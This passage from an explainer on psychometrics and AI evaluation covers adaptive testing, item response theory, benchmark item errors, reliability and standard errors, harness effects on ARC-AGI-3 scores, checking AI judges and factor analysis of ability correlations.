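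The information from each item adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. For a standard error of 0.3, a tester needs a total of about 11. That takes 12 perfectly matched items with *a* = 2, or 178 with *a* = 0.5.

### An adaptive test, step by step

A fixed test wastes time because strong examinees must answer easy items and weak examinees must answer hard ones. A computerized adaptive test chooses each item based on the previous answers. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same procedure for AI systems. Suppose every item in the bank has *a* = 2, and the examinee comes from a group with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

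1. **Estimate.** Before the first answer, the best estimate is the group's average, 0, with a standard error of 1.
2. **Pick the most informative item.** This is an item with a difficulty of 0. The examinee gets it right.
3. **Update.** The estimate rises to 0.52 and the standard error falls to 0.75.
4. **Repeat.** The computer picks an item with a difficulty of about 0.5, and the examinee gets it wrong. The estimate drops to 0.16 and the standard error to 0.59.
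5. **Stop at a set precision.** If the tester wants a standard error of 0.3, the test ends after about eleven items.

The United States military has given an adaptive version of the ASVAB since the 1990s. A computer estimates the applicant's ability after each answer and uses the estimate to choose the next question, and applicants can't go back to change an answer. Unlike in the textbook procedure, each subtest ends after a fixed number of questions, so that all applicants answer the same number. The arithmetic reasoning subtest has 15 questions, compared with 30 on paper. The computer also doesn't always choose the most informative question, because nearly every applicant would then see the same few questions and they would become known. Some applicants also answer unscored trial questions, which the military uses to calibrate new items.

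The number of items that adaptive testing saves varies from test to test. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive reading test for students that reached a reliability of 0.9 with 75 items, compared with 125 when items were selected at random.

### Shorter tests for AI systems

Zhuang and colleagues want AI evaluators to replace fixed benchmarks with adaptive tests. Two of them work at Educational Testing Service, which makes the GRE and TOEFL, so they know the method well and have some stake in it. The team argues that a system that keeps failing hard items doesn't need harder ones. They also say that a trait stays constant during a short test in which the examinee learns nothing, even though the answers fluctuate. For evidence that adaptive tests need fewer items, they rely on other groups' work. One group estimated models' full MMLU scores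 from 100 of the test set's roughly 14,000 items.

Three papers measure how much evaluators can save: *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026).

| | Models used to calibrate | Items | Accuracy |
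|---|---|---|---|
| Kipnis and colleagues | Over 5,000 | 858 instead of 28,632 | Typical error of 1.24 percentage points per benchmark, 0.58 for the overall average |
| Hofmann and colleagues | 102 | 10 to 500 per benchmark | With 10 items, predicted ranks on a related benchmark are off by 10.1 places, against 20.0 for random items |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 55 at a time, from a pool of 65 | 16 | Average error under 7 percentage points on 112 tasks the model had not attempted |

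Kipnis and colleagues used a public leaderboard to collect thousands of models' answers to six benchmarks. They discarded items that over 95% of models got right and items that had no correlation with the total score. They then searched through random samples to cut each benchmark to 350 items, fitted IRT curves, and kept a set of items that gave information across the whole range of ability. To check the selection, they used it to predict the full scores of models they had held back.

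Without any theory, random samples of 200 items or fewer per benchmark still gave a median error below 3 percentage points. Much of the saving is therefore possible because the benchmarks are repetitive, and calibration removes perhaps another point or two of error. That reduction matters for ranking similar models, but even metabench's error of 1.24 points is too large to rank two models that are one point apart.

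Hofmann and colleagues used adaptive testing to track models during training. They saved between 61 and 94 snapshots of each of six models and tested them on the same six benchmarks. They also scored randomly chosen items with IRT, to separate the effect of IRT scoring from the effect of adaptive selection. With ten items, the average error in predicted rank was 20.0 using the share correct, 14.1 using IRT on random items, and 10.1 using IRT on adaptively chosen ones. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so the method hardly mattered for ranking.

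With 500 items, adaptive selection halved the jitter in scores from one snapshot to the next, while IRT on random items didn't reduce it at all. The researchers also tried ending the test once the score reached a set precision. One model needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through, so any fixed number would have been wasteful at one stage or imprecise at the other.

Krumdick and colleagues used a model's answers on some tasks to predict its scores on entirely different tasks, from business calculations to coding. Their version of IRT has one general ability that affects every item, plus three further dimensions. Because an item with a long table can cost 60 times as much to run as a short question about world religions, they divided each item's expected information by its expected length. This cut the tokens (word fragments) a model had to read and write from 141,000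 to 22,000 for the same 7-point error, while simply choosing the cheapest items didn't work.

An average error of 7 points is small enough for deciding which models are worth testing in full, but much too large for choosing between two leading models. After 128 items, the error was still between 5 and 6 points.

Human intelligence tests typically have 15 to 60 items. Gignac and Ilić's *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025) argues that about 60 well-chosen questions can also make a reliable and valid benchmark for AI models. People could then take the same test as the models, which is hardly practical with 14,000 questions, and evaluators could make several equivalent versions.

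Truong and colleagues consider the problem of testing models with fewer items largely solved. They report that adaptive testing of 172 models on 22 benchmarks recovered full scores to within 2% using 1% to 18% of the items. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 items, 31 were enough for a reliability of 0.95. These results are strong, but they come from models and benchmarks that researchers already had plenty of data on.

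### Finding bad items

Calibration can also expose mistakes in test items. If an item's discrimination is negative, examinees become less likely to answer it "correctly" as their ability rises. Zhuang and colleagues describe a check of 60 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The question with the most negative discrimination was paired with an answer that didn't match it. It asked why demand for rentals had decreased, and the answer key had "demand for higher quality housing increased".

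Adaptive tests automatically avoid many mislabelled questions, because these tend to have low discrimination and so carry little information. Hofmann and colleagues compared their selections with a list of MMLU questions that human reviewers had found to be mislabelled. A random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

It is safer to use item statistics to decide which items people should review first than to decide which to delete, because the statistics can't establish that an item is wrong. Strong models may fail a good question because they have all learned the same misconception, and a benchmark needs to keep such questions. If evaluators delete every item on which strong models do badly, they build the existing ranking into the benchmark.

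Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, contain errors. Some have ambiguous wording or wrong answers. In one case the scoring software rejected "$7.00" and accepted "$7". They say removing the flagged items moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth place out of eleven models to second and raised its score from 80.9% to 94.6%.

Removing items alone can't explain such a large rise. Even if the model had failed every deleted item, its score on the rest would be 80.9 divided by 91.2, or 88.7%, which would put it seventh. The researchers may also have corrected the scoring of the remaining items, or one of the figures may be wrong. The errors in GSM8K are a good reason to audit benchmarks, but this jump in rank is poor evidence of how much an audit changes results.

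An audit can also show that the mix of items is unbalanced, even when the answers are right. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) calibrated all 14,042 MMLU test questions on 1,000 models. About 78% of the questions are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so the total score reflects other subjects more than these. A company that used the total score to pick the 50 best models for technical reasoning would miss about 22% of them. MMLU's makers could have prevented this with a test plan that set the balance of subjects in advance.

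Item analysis is weakest on the hardest benchmarks. If every model fails an item, there is no correlation to calculate, and a problem with a wrong answer key looks the same as an extremely difficult one, so someone has to check these items by hand. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which automatic tests decide whether a model's code works. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed. According to the news site The Decoder, at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

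Epoch AI, a research organization, found even more errors in FrontierMath, its own collection of very hard mathematics problems. The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. The problems were meant to challenge the best systems for years, so a model's failure on a faulty one would have seemed unremarkable for a long time.

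### Too few models, and too many relatives

Calibration needs many different examinees. Psychologists can recruit thousands of people from different homes and schools. AI evaluators often have only tens or hundreds of models. Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking one model the same question repeatedly doesn't add examinees.

Many models are also closely related, because developers take a published model, train it a little further and release it under a new name. Only 869 of Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models were distinct, and those came from 50 combinations of model family and size. If 400 of the 1,000 were derived from one model that happened to learn an obscure fact, a question about that fact will look easy, although most of the correct answers result from that one model's training.

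Paquin and Jain split their models at random into two groups of 500 and calibrated the items on each. The two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.99, which shows that the estimates are stable for this population of models. The correlation is little evidence that they would hold for a new family, because a random split puts models from the same family in both groups. Keeping each family within a single group would be a tougher test.

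The shortage gets worse when researchers estimate many abilities at once. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities from the answers of 41 models. It correlated the estimates for each ability with the models' accuracy on the items linked to it, and the correlations were weak where there were fewer than ten items. Even the strong correlations are modest evidence, because the accuracy came from the same kind of data used to estimate the abilities. Better evidence is that 14 of the 19 abilities with enough items gave at least moderately similar rankings across three benchmarks.

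### Parameters that drift

An item's values can change over time. They change slowly for people, as when a technical term becomes an everyday word, but can change much faster for AI models. If a developer trains a new model to write out its reasoning before answering, long calculations may become easy while obscure facts stay as hard as before. Evaluators who keep using the old values will then misjudge both kinds of item. A single item can also suddenly become easy if its answer leaks.

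Drift in item difficulty is hard to detect from the answers alone, because they depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty. If every item became easier by the same amount, the data would look exactly as if every model had improved. Evaluators can see when some items change more than others, but to measure how much the models have improved, they need some items whose difficulty they have good reason to believe has stayed the same.

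As models improve, they also move beyond the range of the calibration. Hofmann and colleagues note that items none of the calibration models solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test given to a much stronger model quickly reaches these items and then has no basis for choosing among them. They therefore recommend refitting the curves regularly with results from newer models. The military can calibrate new questions on the next group of applicants, who will be much like the last, but AI evaluators have to wait until several models at the new level exist.

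### Items that depend on one another

The formulas assume that, among examinees of equal ability, getting one item right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right. Ten questions on the same reading passage break this assumption, because an examinee who misunderstands the passage may miss all ten. In MMLU, questions on the same subject share sources, authors and format. In their study of what makes questions difficult, Paquin and Jain treated MMLU as closer to 57 independent observations, one per subject, than to 14,042.

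Dependence between items makes a test seem more precise than it is. Suppose every item in a bank has an exact duplicate and the examinee answers both. The information formula counts each pair as two independent items, so the calculated standard error is only 71% of the true one. An adaptive test that stops at a set precision would stop too early. Test makers can reduce the problem by limiting how many items come from one passage or topic, or by scoring a group of related items as a unit.

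### Short forms and unfamiliar models

A short form works because the omitted items would have added little information to those that remain. That is true for the models used to choose the items, but may not be for others. Suppose scores on chemistry and law questions rise and fall together across the calibration models. A short form could then leave out chemistry with hardly any loss of accuracy. If a laboratory later trained a model mainly on chemistry, the short form would badly underestimate its ability.

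The published accuracy checks mostly don't test for this. Kipnis and colleagues checked their short form on a tenth of the models from the same leaderboard, where many models are variants of one another. Krumdick and colleagues split their 65 models at random. Their main analysis excluded models that reason at length before answering, although a preliminary check suggested that the results carry over to them. Hofmann and colleagues removed relatives of their six test models from the calibration, which makes their result more convincing. However, those six models have at most 65 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers tested them on old benchmarks.

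A large and varied bank gives some protection. In the AIR-Bench experiment, Truong and colleagues found that the adaptive test performed worse when restricted to 1% of the items. Evaluators can also add a random sample of the omitted items when testing an unfamiliar model. If the model does much better or worse on these than its estimated ability predicts, the evaluators should run the full benchmark.

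## How much of a score is error

Good items make a score more precise, but some error always remains. A man who solves 19 of 26 picture puzzles this morning might solve 17 tomorrow, or 21 from a different set. Psychologists estimate how much scores vary in this way before they interpret anyone's score.

### True scores and standard errors

Classical test theory, which the British psychologist Charles Spearman began in 1904, treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error:

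*X* = *T* + *E*

The true score is the average an examinee would get from repeating the test endlessly under the same conditions, with no memory of earlier attempts. Only what varies between repetitions counts as error, so if poor eyesight lowers somebody's score every time, it lowers the true score too, even if the test isn't meant to measure eyesight. The errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the true scores, so the variance of a group's observed scores is the true-score variance plus the error variance. Reliability is the true-score variance divided by the observed-score variance.

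Nobody can observe true scores, but testers can estimate reliability by measuring the same people twice. If the true scores stay the same and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability. In the test-retest method, people take the same test again days or weeks later. This method counts the effect of a bad night's sleep as error, but people may remember their answers, which makes the test look more reliable than it is. The parallel-forms method avoids this problem by using two versions of the test, with different items matched in content and difficulty. Because the items differ, luck in which ones appear also counts as error.

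A tester can estimate internal consistency from a single sitting by calculating how strongly the items correlate with one another. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha or, for items scored only right or wrong, a version of it called KR-20. This method does not detect error from a bad night's sleep, because tiredness lowers performance on all the items together.

Reliability gives the standard error, the typical size of the error in one person's score:

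standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

For a composite with a standard deviation (SD) of 15 and a reliability of 0.96, that is 15 × √0.04 = 3. The 95% interval is about 6 points either side, so a score of 108 means roughly 102 to 114. When a psychologist compares two people, both scores contain error. The standard error of the difference is about 4.2, and the two need to be more than 8 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On a subtest with a reliability of 0.65, like the WJ V's spoken directions at ages 15 to 19, the interval for one person is about 17 points either side. (The formula gives everyone the same standard error, whereas IRT gives a different one at each level of ability.)

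### When a two-point lead means something

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 benchmark items correctly. If those items are a random sample of the questions the benchmark's makers could have asked, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is 76.5% to 83.5%. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that Jain and colleagues estimated that the limited number of problems in the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench causes variation of about 1 to 1.5%.

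A second model scores 82%. If the models had answered separate sets of 500 items, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.5 points, so a two-point lead would be almost no evidence that the second model is better. Each model would need to answer about 3,000 items before we could distinguish a lead that size from chance.

Models usually answer the same items, which makes their scores much easier to compare. A batch of unusually hard questions lowers both scores without changing the gap, which depends only on the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. A two-point lead on 500 items is ten items. The chance that two equally good models would be at least that far apart depends on how many items only one of them solves. It is about 20% if the leader alone solves 30 items and its rival alone solves 20, but about 1% if those counts are 12 and 2. For a ten-item lead, the chance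 is below 5% when the models disagree on 20 items or fewer.

Readers can't do this calculation from two percentages, so evaluators should publish the answers to each item, or at least the number of disagreements. Leaderboards often use cruder rules. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, a ranking of models on very hard academic questions, one model counts as significantly better than another only if its 95% interval lies entirely above the other's. A model's rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Under this rule, if two models score near 80% on 500 items, the lead must be about 7 points to count as significant, although 5 would be enough if the models answered separate items, and fewer if they answered the same ones. The rule makes false claims of superiority rarer but misses some real differences.

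All of these figures describe the error that comes from which items happened to be in the test. A company that needs exactly those 500 tasks done can ignore that error and look only at how much the results vary from run to run.

### Reliability depends on the group

The same amount of error makes up a larger share of the variation in scores when examinees are similar, which lowers the reliability. The 500-item benchmark discussed earlier has a standard error of 1.8 points, which gives an error variance of 3.2. If researchers give it to a mixture of weak and strong models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 225 / (225 + 3.2), or 0.99. If they give the same questions only to leading models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is still 1.8 points but the reliability falls to 2.25 / (2.25 + 3.2), or 0.41.

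A benchmark's makers can therefore get a high reliability by including many weak models, but this doesn't help a customer choosing among the best three. The standard error is more useful to that customer.

Low reliability also means that the model at the top of a ranking is probably there partly by luck. A true score is usually estimated as the group's average plus the reliability times the observed score's distance from that average. Among the leading models, where the reliability is 0.4, a model that scored 3 points above average would have an estimated true score only 1.2 points above average, assuming the models' errors are unrelated. For a person who scores 130 on the composite, which has a reliability of 0.96, the estimate is 128.8, so the correction hardly matters.

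### Splitting the error by source

Classical theory puts every source of error into one term. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory to separate them. The analyst lists the conditions that could have been different, such as the day, the questions or the person marking the answers, and calls each a facet. The analyst then varies the facets systematically and estimates how much variance each contributes, alone and in combination.

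The estimates show which parts of a test are worth repeating. Suppose researchers test several models with different wordings of the instructions, and true differences between the models have a variance of 25. Wording adds 9, because a wording that helps one model may hurt another, and chance differences between runs add 1.

| Test design | Error variance | Standard error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
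| One wording, one run | 9 + 1 = 10 | 3.2 | 0.71 |
| One wording, ten runs | 9 + 0.1 = 9.1 | 3.0 | 0.73 |
| Ten wordings, one run each | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 | 1.0 | 0.96 |

Repeating one wording ten times is nearly useless here, though it takes as much compute as spreading the ten runs across different wordings. How much the error matters also depends on what the score is for. A wording that lowers every model's score by five points doesn't affect their ranking, but it could make a model miss a fixed pass mark.

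For AI systems, the facets include the run, the wording, the answer format, the tools and surrounding software, and the scorer. Evaluators can remove most of the variation between runs by making the model always choose its most probable next word. The score then repeats almost exactly, but it still depends on one wording. The answer format adds its own errors, such as a model's preference for certain positions among multiple-choice options, or the scoring software's rejection of "$7.00" when it accepted "$7". More runs in the same format would not remove these errors.

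### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) says that few benchmarks of leading models measure consistency across runs or across versions of a task. The paper's own benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, measures both kinds of consistency on easy tasks. In one task, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

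The researchers started with elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. They built a pilot set of 500 prompts, used it to identify 23 narrow skills, and wrote new prompts that each targeted one skill. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple and relatable, and that a failure would be shocking. The finished benchmark has 544 prompts on 20 of the skills, in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

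Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and with four attempts they solved every family at least once. The strictest measure requires a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 85.8% on that measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ran from 7.6 points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text.

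Faisal reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of prompts right on a single attempt and 92.4% of families right every time. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, the model would get only 70% of families right every time. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, it would fail more than half of all 23-step tasks if the errors were independent. If the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of steps, the model may complete far longer tasks made of steps it handles well, but repeatedly fail a task that includes a step it often gets wrong.

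Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" to mean consistently correct answers, whereas in psychometrics it means repeatable scores. A model that failed the same half of the prompts every time would score very poorly on their strict measure, even though its scores would be perfectly repeatable.

The results also don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers chose original prompts that a model had already failed. They also don't show that people are more consistent than models. By Faisal's account, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models. Small differences in the ranking mean little. Prompts in one family are closely related, so the effective sample size is closer to 136 than to 544, and a rough standard error for the top score is 2.3 points. Kelly and colleagues account for the relatedness by resampling whole families when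 they calculate their intervals.

### The ARC-AGI-3 harnesses

The software around a model can affect the model's score much more than chance or wording can. This software, which evaluators call a harness or scaffold, passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model can see of its earlier work.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports same-day results for one model under two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every developer's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI designed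 both features. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, changing the harness shifts the score by 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high one. Changing the effort setting shifts the score by up to 45 points under the Standard harness but by only about 3 under the Provider Adapter. In generalizability theory, effort and harness are facets that interact, which means the effect of effort depends on the harness.

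OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

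Comparing scores from different software harnesses can badly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but part of the published gap came from the change of harness.

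Psychologists distinguish best performance, when people try their hardest in good conditions, from typical performance in ordinary work. Ability tests aim to measure best performance, but evaluators of AI systems have to choose between the two. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products, ChatGPT and Codex. It has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its argument is sound for people who use those products, because the products keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next. A business whose own software discards the reasoning should expect something closer to the Standard result. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues more generally that claims about dependable service should specify the users and the conditions of use.

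The Standard harness is best suited to comparing models under the same minimal conditions. But identical software may handicap a model trained to rely on saved reasoning more than one that wasn't. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which seems the right solution.

Measuring best performance may take even more equipment. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and the model built its own maze solvers and planners. Safety testers who want to know the most a model could do should test it this way, because an attacker would use the best tools. Such a score can't be compared directly with the human results, since the people who played the games had no code or scratch pad. The number of attempts also matters, since one attempt at default settings is close to typical use, while the best of four is closer to best performance.

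### Correcting for harsh and lenient raters

A computer can score a puzzle, but essays, summaries and conversations need a judge, and some judges are harsher than others. A student whose essay goes to a harsh examiner gets a lower mark for the same work. The many-facet Rasch model, which extends a form of IRT with equal discrimination for all items, estimates harshness and corrects for it. For neighbouring marks *k* − 1 and *k*, the formula is:

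log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability of mark *k*, *θ* is the quality of the work, *δ* is the difficulty of the task or criterion, *α* is the rater's severity, and *τ*ₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching mark *k*. Suppose an average examiner is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4. An examiner one unit more severe, choosing between the same two marks, will give the 4 only 27% of the time. The model adjusts for severity, so the essay's estimated quality is the same whichever examiner marked it.

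The correction works only if examiners mark some of the same essays, or are linked through other examiners who do. Otherwise a harsh examiner looks the same as one who received weak essays. The correction also assumes that each examiner is equally harsh with everyone, so it can't fix random marking or prejudice against particular students.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the model to nine AI systems that rated social-media comments for hate speech. The systems answered a ten-item questionnaire that more than 11,000 people had already used to rate about 50,000 comments. A scale built from the AI ratings alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a correlation of 0.92. But the AI systems had a much higher threshold for saying that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. On these items, their use of the five answer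 options also didn't follow the order from weaker to stronger. The systems agreed well with one another about violence (0.76, where 1 is perfect), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

High agreement among AI judges can also mislead because the judges may still disagree with human raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 small AI models with eight human raters on 1,600 summaries of news articles. The AI panel had the higher reliability, 0.95 against 0.86. Most of that advantage could come from the number of raters, because averaging 17 human raters of the same quality would give about 0.93. The two panels' estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37. The rank correlation rose to 0.69 when the comparison included only the seven larger models and the three human experts, so the weak match came partly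 from poor judges on both sides.

The AI panel's ratings were erratic on whether a summary was faithful to its source, while the human panel's ratings were more erratic on whether it read coherently. A team could therefore have people check factual accuracy.

### Checking an AI judge

An internal-consistency coefficient can't show how accurate a judge is. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers for which the correct verdict on each of ten checklist points was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, returned usable verdicts on 180 answers. KR-20, an internal-consistency coefficient, was 0.52 for both the model's verdicts and the correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. The same effect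 gives a benchmark low reliability among similar models.

Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative. The judge was lenient, accepting 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team can see which lines to rewrite. Where no correct verdicts exist, Zhu recommends varying the wording of the judge's instructions to see whether its decisions change. Repeating the same wording shows only the random variation between runs.

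AI judges are least dependable when comparing similar models, which is where evaluators most need them. *Large Language Models* recounts an early study in which Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons without ties, but that agreement fell towards 70% when the models were close in quality. Judges could also favour longer answers or whichever answer came first. Evaluators can address the order effect by running each comparison in both orders.

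The reliability of AI grading also varies too much between settings for a single figure to describe it. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) cites a review of 49 studies by Emirtekin, who found that reliability depended on the model, the prompt, the type of response, how detailed the marking scheme was, and the language and culture. A team that wants to use an AI judge therefore has to test it on the team's own material.

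*AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a judge can replace human annotators. On a dataset with known answers, nine of 45 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, were at least as accurate as the average annotator. Eight of the nine passed the test, and none of the other 36 did. But when annotators barely agree, even a judge that ignores the material can pass, so the paper advises against using the test if human agreement is below 0.2.

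## What the correlations between tests show

A composite score may be hard to interpret even if every subtest has little error. An examiner can add a vocabulary score to a puzzle score whether or not the two tests measure anything in common. To judge whether the sum measures one thing, psychologists check how strongly the subtests correlate. Researchers have recently done the same with AI benchmarks and found that models that do well on one usually do well on the others. Whether this is evidence of general intelligence depends on what correlations can establish.

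### From correlations to factors

Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and their scores correlate like this:

| | Puzzles | Arithmetic | Vocabulary | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Vocabulary | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Repeating digits | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis, the method behind Carroll's list of abilities, can reproduce these correlations with just one underlying dimension, called a factor. Each test's correlation with the factor is called its loading. The loadings here are 0.8 for puzzles, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for vocabulary and 0.5 for digits. Multiplying the loadings of two tests gives the correlation between them, so puzzles and arithmetic correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

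The analyst has to work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. To find the loading for puzzles, the analyst multiplies their correlations with arithmetic and vocabulary, then divides by the correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary. This gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, and the loading is the square root, 0.8. Using digits instead of vocabulary gives 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35, which is also 0.64. If the two results had differed by more than sampling error, one factor would not have been enough to explain the correlations. The 0.64 is also the share of the variation in puzzle scores that the factor accounts for. The other 36% is specific to puzzles or is measurement error.

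Correlations between real tests rarely fit a single factor this exactly. If vocabulary and digits correlated at 0.45, a factor with these loadings would leave 0.15 unexplained. Perhaps the examiner reads both tests aloud, so hearing affects both. The analyst could add a second factor to account for this.

In exploratory factor analysis, the analyst lets every test load on every factor and chooses how many factors to keep. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than its counterpart in random data of the same size. With two or more factors, many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well, so the analyst picks a set that is easy to interpret and names the factors. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides in advance which tests load on which factors, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks how closely the model reproduces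 the correlations. This is a stronger test of a theory because the model can fail to fit the correlations, but it loses that advantage if the analyst keeps changing the model until it fits.

Many theories of human ability include both a general factor and narrower ones, commonly arranged in one of two ways. In a hierarchical model, the general factor affects the narrower factors, which in turn affect the tests. Suppose vocabulary loads 0.8 on a verbal factor, which loads 0.75 on the general factor. Vocabulary's loading on the general factor is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A reading test that loads 0.6 on the verbal factor has a general loading of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. In this model, the balance between general and purely verbal ability has to be the same for both tests.

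A bifactor model drops that restriction. Every test loads directly on the general factor and also on one narrower factor, which is uncorrelated with the general one. The reading test could then load 0.3 on the general factor and 0.5 on the verbal one. A bifactor model usually fits better because of this freedom, but it can also fit quirks of the data. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that bifactor models of human data tend to overestimate the strength of the general factor.

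### Why people's scores rise and fall together

People's scores on nearly all tests of mental ability correlate positively with each other. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac cite earlier research that found an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. They also cite research in which a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores. Other studies they cite found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer.

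The average correlation and the size of the general factor are largely the same fact. Principal component analysis, a simpler relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the first component's share of the total variation is:

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If 12 tests all correlate with each other at *r* = 0.45, the first principal component accounts for 5.95 / 12, or about 50%, of the total variance. At *r* = 0.73, it accounts for about 75%. Even if the tests were completely uncorrelated, it would account for 1/12, or about 8%, because a component also includes variation that the tests don't share. A common factor covers only the shared variation, so it would account for 45% of the total at *r* = 0.45 and 73% at *r* = 0.73. A researcher who reports a high average correlation and then a large general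 factor is therefore reporting the same finding twice.

Psychologists disagree about why the correlations are positive. Charles Spearman thought there was a common cause, a kind of mental energy that every task uses. Later versions of this theory propose a property of the brain instead, such as how quickly or efficiently it processes information.

Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind consists of many small, unrelated processes, and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests then share about a quarter of all the processes, or half of those each one uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though no process is used in every test. In 2016 Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a modern version in which many tests overlap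 because they draw on the same processes of attention and working memory.

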